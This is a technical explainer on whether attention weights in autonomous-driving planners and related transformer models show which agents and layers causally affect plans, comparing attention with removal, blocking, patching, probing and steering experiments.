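Lusvarghi and Gozalvez define the relevance of object o as

R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

Here Δv is the change in planned speed from removing the object, and ADE is the average distance between the planned paths with and without it. An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. If removing the crossing car raises the planned speed by 5 m/s and shifts the path by 0.3 metres, R is the larger of 2.5 and 0.2, so the car is relevant.

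The two divisors are noise floors. PlanT 2.0 encodes each object's place in the input list, so reordering the same objects can change its plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes and set each floor at their 99th percentile.

They then calculated an attention score for each object, using only the output tokens that affect speed or steering:

- **Last** averages the attention weights over the heads of the last layer.
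- **Sum** adds up the weights from all heads and layers, as Renz and colleagues did.
- **Rollout** multiplies the layers together after allowing for the residual stream.

The method uses a threshold, β, to turn the scores into a list of supposedly relevant objects. Starting with the highest score, it divides each score by the next one down. It stops at the first ratio above β and selects every object ranked above that gap. Suppose four objects score 0.30, 0.26, 0.08 and 0.07. The ratios are 1.15, 3.25 and 1.14. With β = 1.1, the method selects only the first object. With β = 2, it selects the first two, and with β = 4, it selects none.

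Last had the lowest recall and precision at every threshold. Recall is the share of relevant objects that the method selects, and precision is the share of selected objects that are relevant. Sum had higher recall than Rollout but lower precision. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that Rollout favours objects that receive attention in many layers, whereas Sum can also give a high score to an object that receives strong attention in only a few heads.

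The next table gives Sum's best recall, at β = 1.1, and its best precision, at β = 2. No single threshold gives both. The precision figures are for scenes in which the method selected one object.

| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane, straight | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Multi-lane, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
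| Single-lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Multi-lane, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

On a straight single-lane road, selecting objects by attention nearly always includes the one relevant object, but most of the selected objects are irrelevant. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute this to the model's tendency to attend to the vehicle directly ahead. PlanT 2.0 learned from an expert that adjusts its speed to that vehicle, but a vehicle ahead that is pulling away may not affect the plan. A rule that always selects the vehicle ahead might have similar recall and precision here.

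Precision is also low because some scenes contain no relevant object. Those scenes are excluded from recall, but every object selected in them lowers precision. On these roads, attention usually finds the relevant object when there is one, so most of the errors probably come from scenes without one. The attention ranking always has a top object, even if removing it would leave the plan unchanged. Attention may therefore be better for identifying the most relevant car than for determining whether any car is relevant.

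Precision also depends on the noise floors. Suppose the method selects the car ahead in 100 scenes. Removing that car changes the planned speed by more than 2 m/s in 28 scenes and by 1 to 2 m/s in another 30. With the same model and the same attention, precision is 28% with a floor of 2 m/s and 58% with a floor of 1 m/s.

The selection rule may largely explain the poor results for two relevant objects. With β = 1.1, the list ends after the first object whenever its score is more than 10% higher than the second object's. A method that selects one object per scene can reach a recall of at most 50% when two are relevant. If Sum always selected just one, a recall of 48.6% would mean that its choice was relevant about 97% of the time. The other relevant object could still have ranked second.

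Lusvarghi and Gozalvez show individual scenes where attention misses an important car. At intersections with a single relevant object, attention missed that object roughly 15% of the time. These misses are harder to attribute to the selection rule, because selecting only the top object would have been enough if it had been the relevant one. Attention is therefore least dependable where the ego vehicle has to deal with crossing traffic.

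The poor result for the last layer may not apply to every design. In MTR, the decoder's last layer attends to agent encodings that stay the same across decoder layers, unlike the object tokens in PlanT 2.0. In LaneGCN, which has only two interaction layers, the last layer did as well as the alternatives.

### How a group can matter when the ranking is poor

The large effect in VLG-Drive could occur even if attention is a poor guide to which individual agents affect the plan. Suppose a scene contains 40 agents, only the one ranked third by attention affects the plan, and removing that agent moves the planned positions by 3 metres.

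Removing the top five agents together also moves the plan by 3 metres. Five random agents include the important one in one case out of eight, so removing them moves the plan by 0.375 metres on average. Removing the bottom five does not change the plan. The top group has eight times the effect of a random group, even though four of its five members, including the highest-ranked, are irrelevant.

The studies also intervene in different places. VLG-Drive changes the features that the decoder reads, so attention weights directly limit each cell's effect. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez remove an object before the first layer, which also removes any information it would have passed to other tokens. The crossing car can affect the plan through those tokens even if the output tokens barely attend to it.

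Removing agents one at a time can miss those that have the same effect, like the two pedestrians who both block a car's path. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) avoids this by starting with an empty road and adding one object at a time.

Adding objects one at a time has the opposite weakness, because some agents matter only in combination. The table gives invented planned speeds in metres per second for two situations. In the first, cars A and B each block a left turn. In the second, A is a slow car ahead and B occupies the lane the ego would use to overtake A.

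| Cars present | Blocked left turn | Blocked overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 8 | 14 |
| A only | 0 | 14 |
| B only | 0 | 14 |
| A and B | 0 | 9 |

At the left turn, adding either car to the empty road lowers the speed by 8 m/s, but removing either from the full scene has no effect on it. When the ego wants to overtake, removing either car raises the speed by 5 m/s, but adding either to the empty road has no effect. An analyst who uses only one of these tests will miss the effect of both cars in one of the situations.

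This affects the results for PlanT 2.0, because Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used removal as their reference. If attention highlights one of two cars that each block a junction, the comparison counts that as a mistake. Precision at intersections may therefore be somewhat higher than the table shows.

Removing a group of objects can also reveal dependence that people wouldn't expect. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones behind a roadworks sign, PlanT 2.0 no longer steered around the obstacle, even though the sign was still there. The plan depended on the cones as a group, so removing just one might have changed little.

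### Validating attention in a new model

Before using attention to identify important agents, an analyst can check it against removal in the same model.

1. **Build an intervention baseline.** Mask each agent in turn without changing the others' places in the input, and record the change in planned speed and position. Add each agent to an otherwise empty scene as well, and remove pairs that might have the same effect. Human labels aren't a substitute. Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023), in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, asked people to mark whatever they would watch out for, which includes cars that might become dangerous but don't currently affect the plan.

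2. **Measure the noise floor.** Rerun unchanged scenes with the agents in different orders and, if the model samples its plans, with different sampling seeds. If 1% of irrelevant agents exceed the floor by chance, a scene with 30 of them will have 0.3 false positives on average. Averaging each plan over 16 random orders would reduce independent noise to about a quarter, so the analyst could detect smaller effects without accepting more false positives. Reporting precision for several floors shows how much it depends on this choice.

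3. **Compare rankings within each scene.** If removal identifies two relevant agents, check how many of them are among the top two by attention. This avoids a cut-off such as β. Do the same for the nearest agents and for the car directly ahead, because attention is useful as an indicator only if it does better than such rules. Score the layers separately as well as together, since a total can hide a layer that ranks agents well.

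4. **Add random and bottom-ranked controls.** Remove the top three agents, three random ones, the bottom three and the nearest three from the original input. Groups of equal size matter because removing more agents usually changes the plan more. The random group should be drawn several times, since a single draw may happen to include the crossing car. If the nearest three have as much effect as the top three, the group test gives no reason to prefer attention to distance.

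5. **Separate scenes by the number of relevant agents.** Scenes with none show whether attention raises false alarms, and those with one show whether it finds the right agent. Scenes with several show whether it also finds the others. A single average would mostly reflect whichever type is most common, and on quiet roads that may be scenes in which no agent matters.

6. **Repeat the test with several training seeds.** Attention and removal effects must come from the same trained network, because both can vary between networks. Jost and colleagues found that models with the same design and data benefited from different neighbours. For a small planner, this step is affordable: Gerstenecker and colleagues trained PlanT 2.0 from three seeds, and each run took about six hours on two graphics cards. If attention matches removal in only one of the three, the analyst can't assume that it will still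 do so after the next round of training.

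## Locating the layers that use other agents

Removing the crossing car can show that the plan depends on it, but not which layers bring in the information. Attention blocking can identify those layers because it lets the early layers run normally and changes only what the ego's token can attend to in later layers.

### Blocking from one layer onwards

The test has four steps:

1. Run the planner on a scene and save its plan.
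2. Choose a layer l. In that layer and all later ones, set the ego's attention scores for other agents' tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head. These tokens then have a weight of zero, and the remaining weights still add up to one.
3. Run the planner again and record D(l), the average distance between the new plan and the saved one.
4. Repeat for every l and average D(l) over many scenes.

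Blocking from layer l and blocking from layer l + 1 differ only in whether the ego can read from other agents in layer l. The difference D(l) − D(l + 1) therefore estimates how much reading from other agents in layer l matters. For the last layer, the difference is D(l). The table gives invented values for a decoder with four layers.

| Layer l | Other-agent share | D(l) in metres | Drop to the next layer |
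|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Most of the attention to other agents that affects the plan occurs in layer 2. Layer 4 attends to other agents the most, but blocking that attention moves the plan by only 5 cm.

D(l) locates where information passes from other agents' tokens to the ego's token, not where the network uses it. Layer 4's feed-forward part could still make important use of information that layer 2 brought in.

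Comparing distances can also miss an effect. Suppose blocking from layer 3 moves the plan half a metre to the left, and blocking from layer 2 moves it half a metre to the right. D is 0.5 in both cases, so the difference is zero, even though layer 2's reading moves the plan by a metre. The analyst should also measure the distance between the two blocked plans.

Two controls help show that the effect comes from losing information about other agents. One is to block an equal number of map tokens in the same layers. The other is to run the test in scenes where removing the other agents leaves the plan unchanged. If D(l) is just as large in those scenes, the blocking itself is disturbing the network.

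### A worked case from a text model

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) ran similar tests on Laya, a 28-layer text model that answers multiple-choice questions in one pass. Each option has a marker token followed by a short name and a description. The network computes an option's score from its marker, much as a planner computes the plan from the ego's token.

Khan and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned version of Laya relies on names by moving each name to another option's description. The model then chose the option with the correct name, and so the wrong description, on 66.9% of 320 questions. They also blocked each marker from attending to its own option's name, in windows of four layers rather than in every layer from l onwards.

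Blocking layers 14 to 17, counting from zero, lowered the rate from 66.9% to 16.2%. Accuracy stayed at 90% when the names were in their proper places, so the block did not damage the model in general. Blocking the markers from the question, the text or the other options in any window changed the rate by at most 5.9 percentage points.

Across 13 windows, the markers' attention to names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking it. The windows overlap, so they provide fewer than 13 independent observations. Attention to names was also high in layers 5 and 6, but blocking it in any window within layers 0 to 7 lowered the rate by at most 0.6 points.

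An individual head's attention to names did not predict the effect of removing that head; the correlation across 448 heads was 0.01. The head with the most attention to names (74.8%) is not among the 20 heads with the largest effects. The head with the second-largest effect gives almost no attention to names.

However, the window test blocks only attention to names, whereas the head test replaces a head's whole output with an average. A head that never attends to names can still matter in the head test because it prepares information for heads that do. A fairer test would block attention to names in one head at a time. The head effects are also small, and they are noisy because Khan and colleagues measured them on only 80 questions.

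Before running the experiments, the researchers predicted that the model would read names in the first third of its layers. That prediction was wrong, as were eight of the other 11 they could score. Guessing the important layers of a driving model from its design could easily go wrong too.

### When the ego's token is already mixed

Blocking isolates a layer only if the ego has no other source of information about the crossing car. A high D(3) shows that reading from layer 3 onwards matters, but a low D(3) could still occur if the later layers use information about the car that leaked from earlier layers.

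Information about the car can also come through other tokens, such as the ego's own tokens at other moments in the model by Ngiam and colleagues, or the tokens for pieces of road in MTR. If removing the car from the input moves the plan by 1.4 metres but D(1) is only 1.0, some of the information may be reaching the plan by one of these routes.

Activation patching can help here. The analyst runs the planner on two scenes that differ only in one neighbour, and copies selected vectors from one run into the other. Suppose that in scene A the crossing car drives on and the ego plans a speed of 2 m/s. In scene B the same car turns away, and the ego plans 10 m/s. The analyst reruns scene B, but replaces the ego's token after layer l with the one from scene A. The share of the effect that this restores is

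restoration = (speed in B − speed after patching) / (speed in B − speed in A)

| Ego's token copied after layer | Planned speed (m/s) | Restoration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

These invented values match the blocking example, in which layer 1 accounts for 10% of D(1) and the first two layers together account for 70%. Unlike blocking, patching transfers all the information about the crossing car that has reached the ego's token, whether directly or through a piece of road.

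To isolate layer 3, the analyst can leave the ego's token alone and replace only the neighbour's keys and values in that layer. The ego's token then still enters layer 3 with information from scene B, and only the information it gets from the neighbour in that layer changes. The ego also still has a neighbour to attend to, so its attention doesn't have to shift to other tokens.

Khan and colleagues checked their result by patching. They copied vectors from a run with the original names into a run with the swapped names, and measured how much of the correct description's lead over the other options returned. The table gives the results for the two schemas (types of question) on which they had selected components.

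| Vectors copied | After layer 8 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| names | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Up to layer 12, correcting the markers has almost no effect, because they still take in information from the swapped names in later layers. Correcting the names works until the markers have taken in that information, and then gradually stops working. The change happens mostly around layer 16, which agrees with the blocking test. In a driving model, the ego's token would correspond to the markers and the crossing car's token to the names.

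### Choosing scenes and controls for patching

The two runs have to stay comparable. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) tried to create pairs of runs by deleting the action that a website-navigating model had chosen. One step later, the two runs chose the same action in only 28.1% of cases and were often on quite different pages, so swapping vectors between them would have mixed many differences at once. For a planner, the analyst should patch within a single planning call, before the ego has driven to different places in the two runs.

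The tokens in the two runs also have to line up. Replacing or redirecting a neighbour keeps the number of tokens the same, but deleting a neighbour may change it. Khan and colleagues could patch only the 86% of names that had the same number of tokens in both runs. The image edits by Manalu and colleagues produce well-matched inputs, but the model then writes a new explanation, so the tokens after that explanation may no longer line up.

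The choice of second scene also determines what the experiment tests. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes this point about multiple-choice questions, where swapping the letters of two answers tests something different from swapping their content. At the junction, changing the crossing car's speed tests whether the plan depends on when the car will arrive. Replacing the car with a parked one changes both its speed and its position.

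A successful patch may transfer a decision instead of information about the car. If the model computes the plan from the ego's token alone, copying that token after the last layer always restores the whole plan, even if the ego had stopped for a red light rather than for the car.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) includes two controls for this problem in a language model. One copies a vector from a correct answer to a different question, to test whether a vector from any correct answer would have the same effect. The other copies a vector from another wrong answer to the same question, to test whether any change would have that effect.

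For the junction, the first control would use an ego token from a scene where the ego brakes for a red light. If that token also makes the ego brake in scene B, the patched layer probably already encodes a decision to brake. The second control could use a version of scene B where the neighbour is a different car that also turns away. That patch should leave the plan nearly unchanged.

### Information that is present but not necessarily used

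A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict some fact from a network's vectors. If a probe can predict the crossing car's future position from the ego's token in layer 2, the token contains information about that position, but the planner may not use it.

*Interpreting the Planning and Reasoning Ability of Imitation Learning in Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 workshop paper by Jeon, Kim and colleagues, studies a driving model that learned by imitating recorded drivers. They trained versions of the model on 100 to 10,000 scenes from the Waymo dataset. Linear probes then predicted which of 64 grid squares the ego vehicle and other vehicles would occupy one to four seconds later. The probes used the raw input, an early attention layer or a late one.

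The probes were right about the ego vehicle at least 40% of the time at every horizon, but their F1 score for other vehicles stayed below 20%. With more training data, probes on the network's layers improved for both the ego and other vehicles, and their advantage over the raw input grew for other vehicles. Over the same range of training data, collisions with vehicles in unseen scenes fell from 19.0% to 6.9%.

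Jeon and colleagues conclude that the model gradually learns to reason about other vehicles. The comparison with the raw input supports part of this by showing that the network makes the vehicles' future positions easier to decode. But the fall in collisions doesn't show that the network uses those positions, because decoding and collision avoidance could both improve with training for separate reasons.

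The low F1 scores don't show that the model ignores other vehicles. They average over many vehicles that don't affect the ego vehicle, and avoiding a collision may not require knowing another vehicle's exact position.

Probing two layers also can't show where the information enters. The early and late layers gave similar results overall, though the late layer did somewhat worse for positions further in the future. Jeon and colleagues leave interventions on the model's plans to future work.

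In Laya, a probe could identify an option's name from its marker with at least 90% accuracy from layer 0 onwards, but the blocking effect was concentrated in layers 14 to 19. Khan and colleagues also tried to erase information by removing the direction that a probe had found. This changed nothing, but the edit altered the scores even less than removing a random direction did, so the null result is uninformative.

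A model can also use information that a probe fails to find. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, small transformers continue number sequences and have to infer which of two rules applies. Probes of single-layer models did little better than chance at identifying the rule. But when the early part of a sequence was random and only a short ending followed a rule, one- and two-layer models still predicted the next number with at least 98% accuracy. The single-layer models must have used information about the rule in a form or place that the probes missed.

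The most convincing studies combine both methods. Askari and colleagues describe a study of a chess network in which probes found the best move several turns ahead, and patching showed that the network needed this information in certain positions. They also describe a study in which probes predicted a network's actions about 50 steps ahead in the puzzle game Sokoban. Changing the internal vectors that the probes read changed how the network played.

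Wagner's *Interpretable Representation Learning for Motion Forecasting* compared probes with interventions at three depths of an encoder. The probes classified an agent's own speed about equally well at all three. Wagner then added a vector representing higher or lower speed at each depth and measured how closely the forecast speed followed the strength of the edit. R² was 0.98 at the last two depths but only 0.65 at the first.

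Similar probe results can therefore accompany different responses to an intervention. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because R² also depends on the scale of the response, and the ordinary correlation fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. The experiment also concerns an agent's own motion, not its response to other agents.

In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of evidence in models that predict both the scene and the ego's actions. Their benchmark measures how well internal features match things such as cars and traffic lights, and they state that its overall score does not measure causal relevance. To test for an effect, they changed selected features and prevented simulated collisions in two scenes they had chosen. The result shows that such features can affect driving, but not how often they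 do.

### Reading a trajectory after each layer

In MTR and GameFormer, the analyst can compare each layer's forecast with and without the crossing car instead of training a probe. If the two forecasts first differ after layer 2, information about the car has affected the forecast by then.

But the later layers may not rely on the earlier forecast. Layer 4 could attend to the car's token again and output a braking plan even if layer 2 had not. In MTR, the analyst can test this by overwriting the trajectory that layer 2 passes on and checking whether the final plan changes. An unchanged plan would not rule out that layer 4 relies on layer 2's result, because part of that result also travels through the residual stream.

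If the intermediate layers have no prediction heads, the analyst could apply the final head to their vectors. A strange trajectory might then mean only that the final head cannot decode an early layer's vectors. Training a new head for each layer avoids this problem, but each new head is just another probe.

### Adding attention to a car

In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) increased attention to another vehicle instead of blocking it. They studied Alpamayo-R1, which processes camera images, writes an explanation and then generates a trajectory. In simulated lane-change scenes, they used a detector to locate the vehicle ahead, added 4 to the attention scores of the image tokens covering that vehicle, and measured how far the planned path moved.

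The table gives the average change in five scenes, depending on which of the 36 layers they steered.

| Layers steered | Mean path change (cm) |
|---|---|
| first 8 | 2.0 |
| middle 8 | 9.7 |
| last 4 | 11.5 |
| last 8 | 16.7 |
| last 16 | 42.0 |
| all 36 | 67.6 |

Among the three groups of eight layers, the last has the largest effect, and Prasad and colleagues conclude that late layers dominate. But extending the steering from the last 16 layers to all 36 adds another 25.6 cm, more than steering the last eight alone produces, so earlier layers also seem to contribute a good deal when the later ones are steered too. The exact sizes are uncertain because there are only five scenes.

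The effects of the three groups of eight layers sum to 28.4 cm, far below 67.6 cm, but the groups leave out 12 layers, so the gap does not prove that the effects fail to add up. A proper test would be to steer the first 20 layers alone and compare the result with 25.6 cm.

A layer's sensitivity to added attention is also different from how much it normally uses other agents. Adding 4 to an attention score multiplies its exponential by about 55, but the effect on the attention weight depends on the starting weight. The next table treats the car as a single token.

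| Normal weight on the car | Weight after adding 4 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.998 |

A layer that normally gives the car an attention weight of 0.01 may barely use it, yet raising the weight to 0.36 may have a large effect. In a layer that already gives the car 0.90, raising the weight can have little effect, even if the plan depends heavily on the information that layer takes from the car. Blocking attention to the car would instead have little effect in the first layer and a large effect in the second.

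The intervention also affected only the stage that generates the trajectory, not the earlier stage in which the model processes the images and writes its explanation. The small effect of the first eight layers therefore does not show how information about the vehicle ahead spreads to other tokens during the earlier stage.

The experiment also does not show that the model responded to the vehicle itself, because Prasad and colleagues did not steer an equal number of tokens showing empty road. They call this the most important missing experiment. In the scenes they could assess, the path tended to move towards the vehicle. They do not claim that the steered plans are better.

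Alpamayo-R1 generates trajectories partly at random, so the steering experiments used the same random seed with and without steering. In three scenes, changing the seed moved the path by 3.23 metres on average, while steering moved it by 0.11 metres, so chance differences would have hidden the effect of steering if the seeds had not been paired. Blocking studies need to pair seeds for the same reason.

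### Heads that follow the path without determining it

Attention can also follow from a decision the network has already made. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, studied a model that generates video from text by removing noise in 50 steps. In their main example, a basketball falls and bounces. In many heads, attention to the word "basketball" settles on the ball's future path within the first few steps.

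The researchers sorted the attention heads by how clearly their attention followed the path and by their estimated causal contribution. They then removed whole groups of heads and looked at the video.

| Attention follows the path | Estimated contribution | Effect of removing the heads |
|---|---|---|
| yes | high | the path collapses |
| yes | low | the ball starts slightly elsewhere, but its overall path is unchanged |
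| no | high | the path is unchanged |
| no | low | the path is unchanged if the heads of the first two layers stay |

When the last group included heads from the first two layers, removing it left the ball motionless. This suggests that some heads can be necessary even though their attention does not reflect the path.

Li and colleagues suggest that the heads in the first row write information about the motion into the residual stream, which leads the heads in the second row to attend to the path. Similarly, at the junction, once layer 2 has brought in information about the crossing car, the ego's query in layer 4 may match that car's key more closely. The attention to the car in layer 4 would then result from the earlier reading, and blocking attention in layer 4 might change nothing.

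The third row shows that causal estimates can also mislead. These heads had high estimated contributions, but removing them did not change the ball's path. The estimate measures changes in the model's output where the ball appears, which can include changes in the ball's size and appearance. An analyst studying a planner would have the same problem if they measured any change in the ego's final vector instead of the change in the plan. The video study concerns a single moving object, so it offers a possible explanation for driving models but is not evidence about them.

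### Compensation and effects that do not add up

A layer can look unimportant because another layer supplies the same information. For example, layers 2 and 3 might each supply the ego with the crossing car's arrival time. Blocking either layer alone would have no effect, but blocking both would move the plan by 0.6 metres. Measured by D(l), the whole effect would appear to come from layer 2, since D(2) would be 0.6 and D(3) would be zero.

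Blocking from the first layer up to layer l would attribute the effect to layer 3 instead. Running the test in both directions reveals the redundancy. For a small decoder, the analyst can even block every combination of layers and calculate Shapley values, with layers taking the place of neighbours in the earlier removal test. Four layers have 16 combinations and MTR's six have 64.

In Laya, blocking a single layer had an effect of at most 41.2 points, compared with 50.7 for blocking layers 14 to 17 together. The effect was even more distributed across heads. No single head changed the rate by more than 8.8 points, and removing the ten heads with the largest effects lowered it only from 75.0% to 66.9% on the question types that Khan and colleagues held out for testing.

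A second source of information can also outweigh the first. Khan and colleagues examined a version of Laya trained on misplaced names, which chose the option with the correct name only 11.2% of the time. When they blocked its markers from attending to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the rate rose to 55.9%. The model was still reading the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them.

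A red light could hide the effect of the crossing car in the same way. If the ego would stop for the light anyway, D(l) is zero in every layer, even though the ego's token may contain all the information needed to yield to the car. Blocking both the light and the car, or choosing scenes with a green light, would reveal the dependence.

Interventions also produce vectors that the network never encountered in training. If the crossing car normally receives 73% of the ego's attention in some layer, blocking attention to the car nearly quadruples the weights on everything else. Replacing the car's value vector with an average, while keeping the original weights, avoids this shift. A value vector from a matched scene is a more realistic replacement than an average. A result that holds under all three methods is less likely to come from the intervention itself.

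### What each result permits

The table assumes paired seeds, several training runs, and scenes in which removing another agent from the input changes the plan.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Other-agent attention peaks in a late layer, but blocking from that layer on changes little | The plan does not need that layer's reading in these scenes, at least while earlier layers can read. |
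| D(l) stays high up to the last layer | The last layer's reading affects the plan even after all earlier reading. |
| D(1) is near zero | The information reaches the ego before the decoder or through other tokens, or another cause produces the same plan. |
| Blocking single layers changes little, but blocking all of them changes a lot | Several layers can supply the information, so no single layer is responsible. |
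| Copying the ego's token restores the plan from layer l on, and a token from an unrelated braking scene does not | By layer l, the ego's token contains what the plan needs to know about this neighbour. |
| Both tokens restore the plan | The ego's token may contain only a decision to brake. |
| A probe or intermediate forecast reveals the neighbour's motion, but no intervention changes the plan | The information is present, with no evidence that the plan uses it. |
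| A probe fails, but replacing the neighbour's keys and values changes the plan | The layer uses information about the neighbour that the probe could not decode. |
| Adding attention to a car changes the plan | The layer can pass on information that affects the plan, but may not normally do so. |
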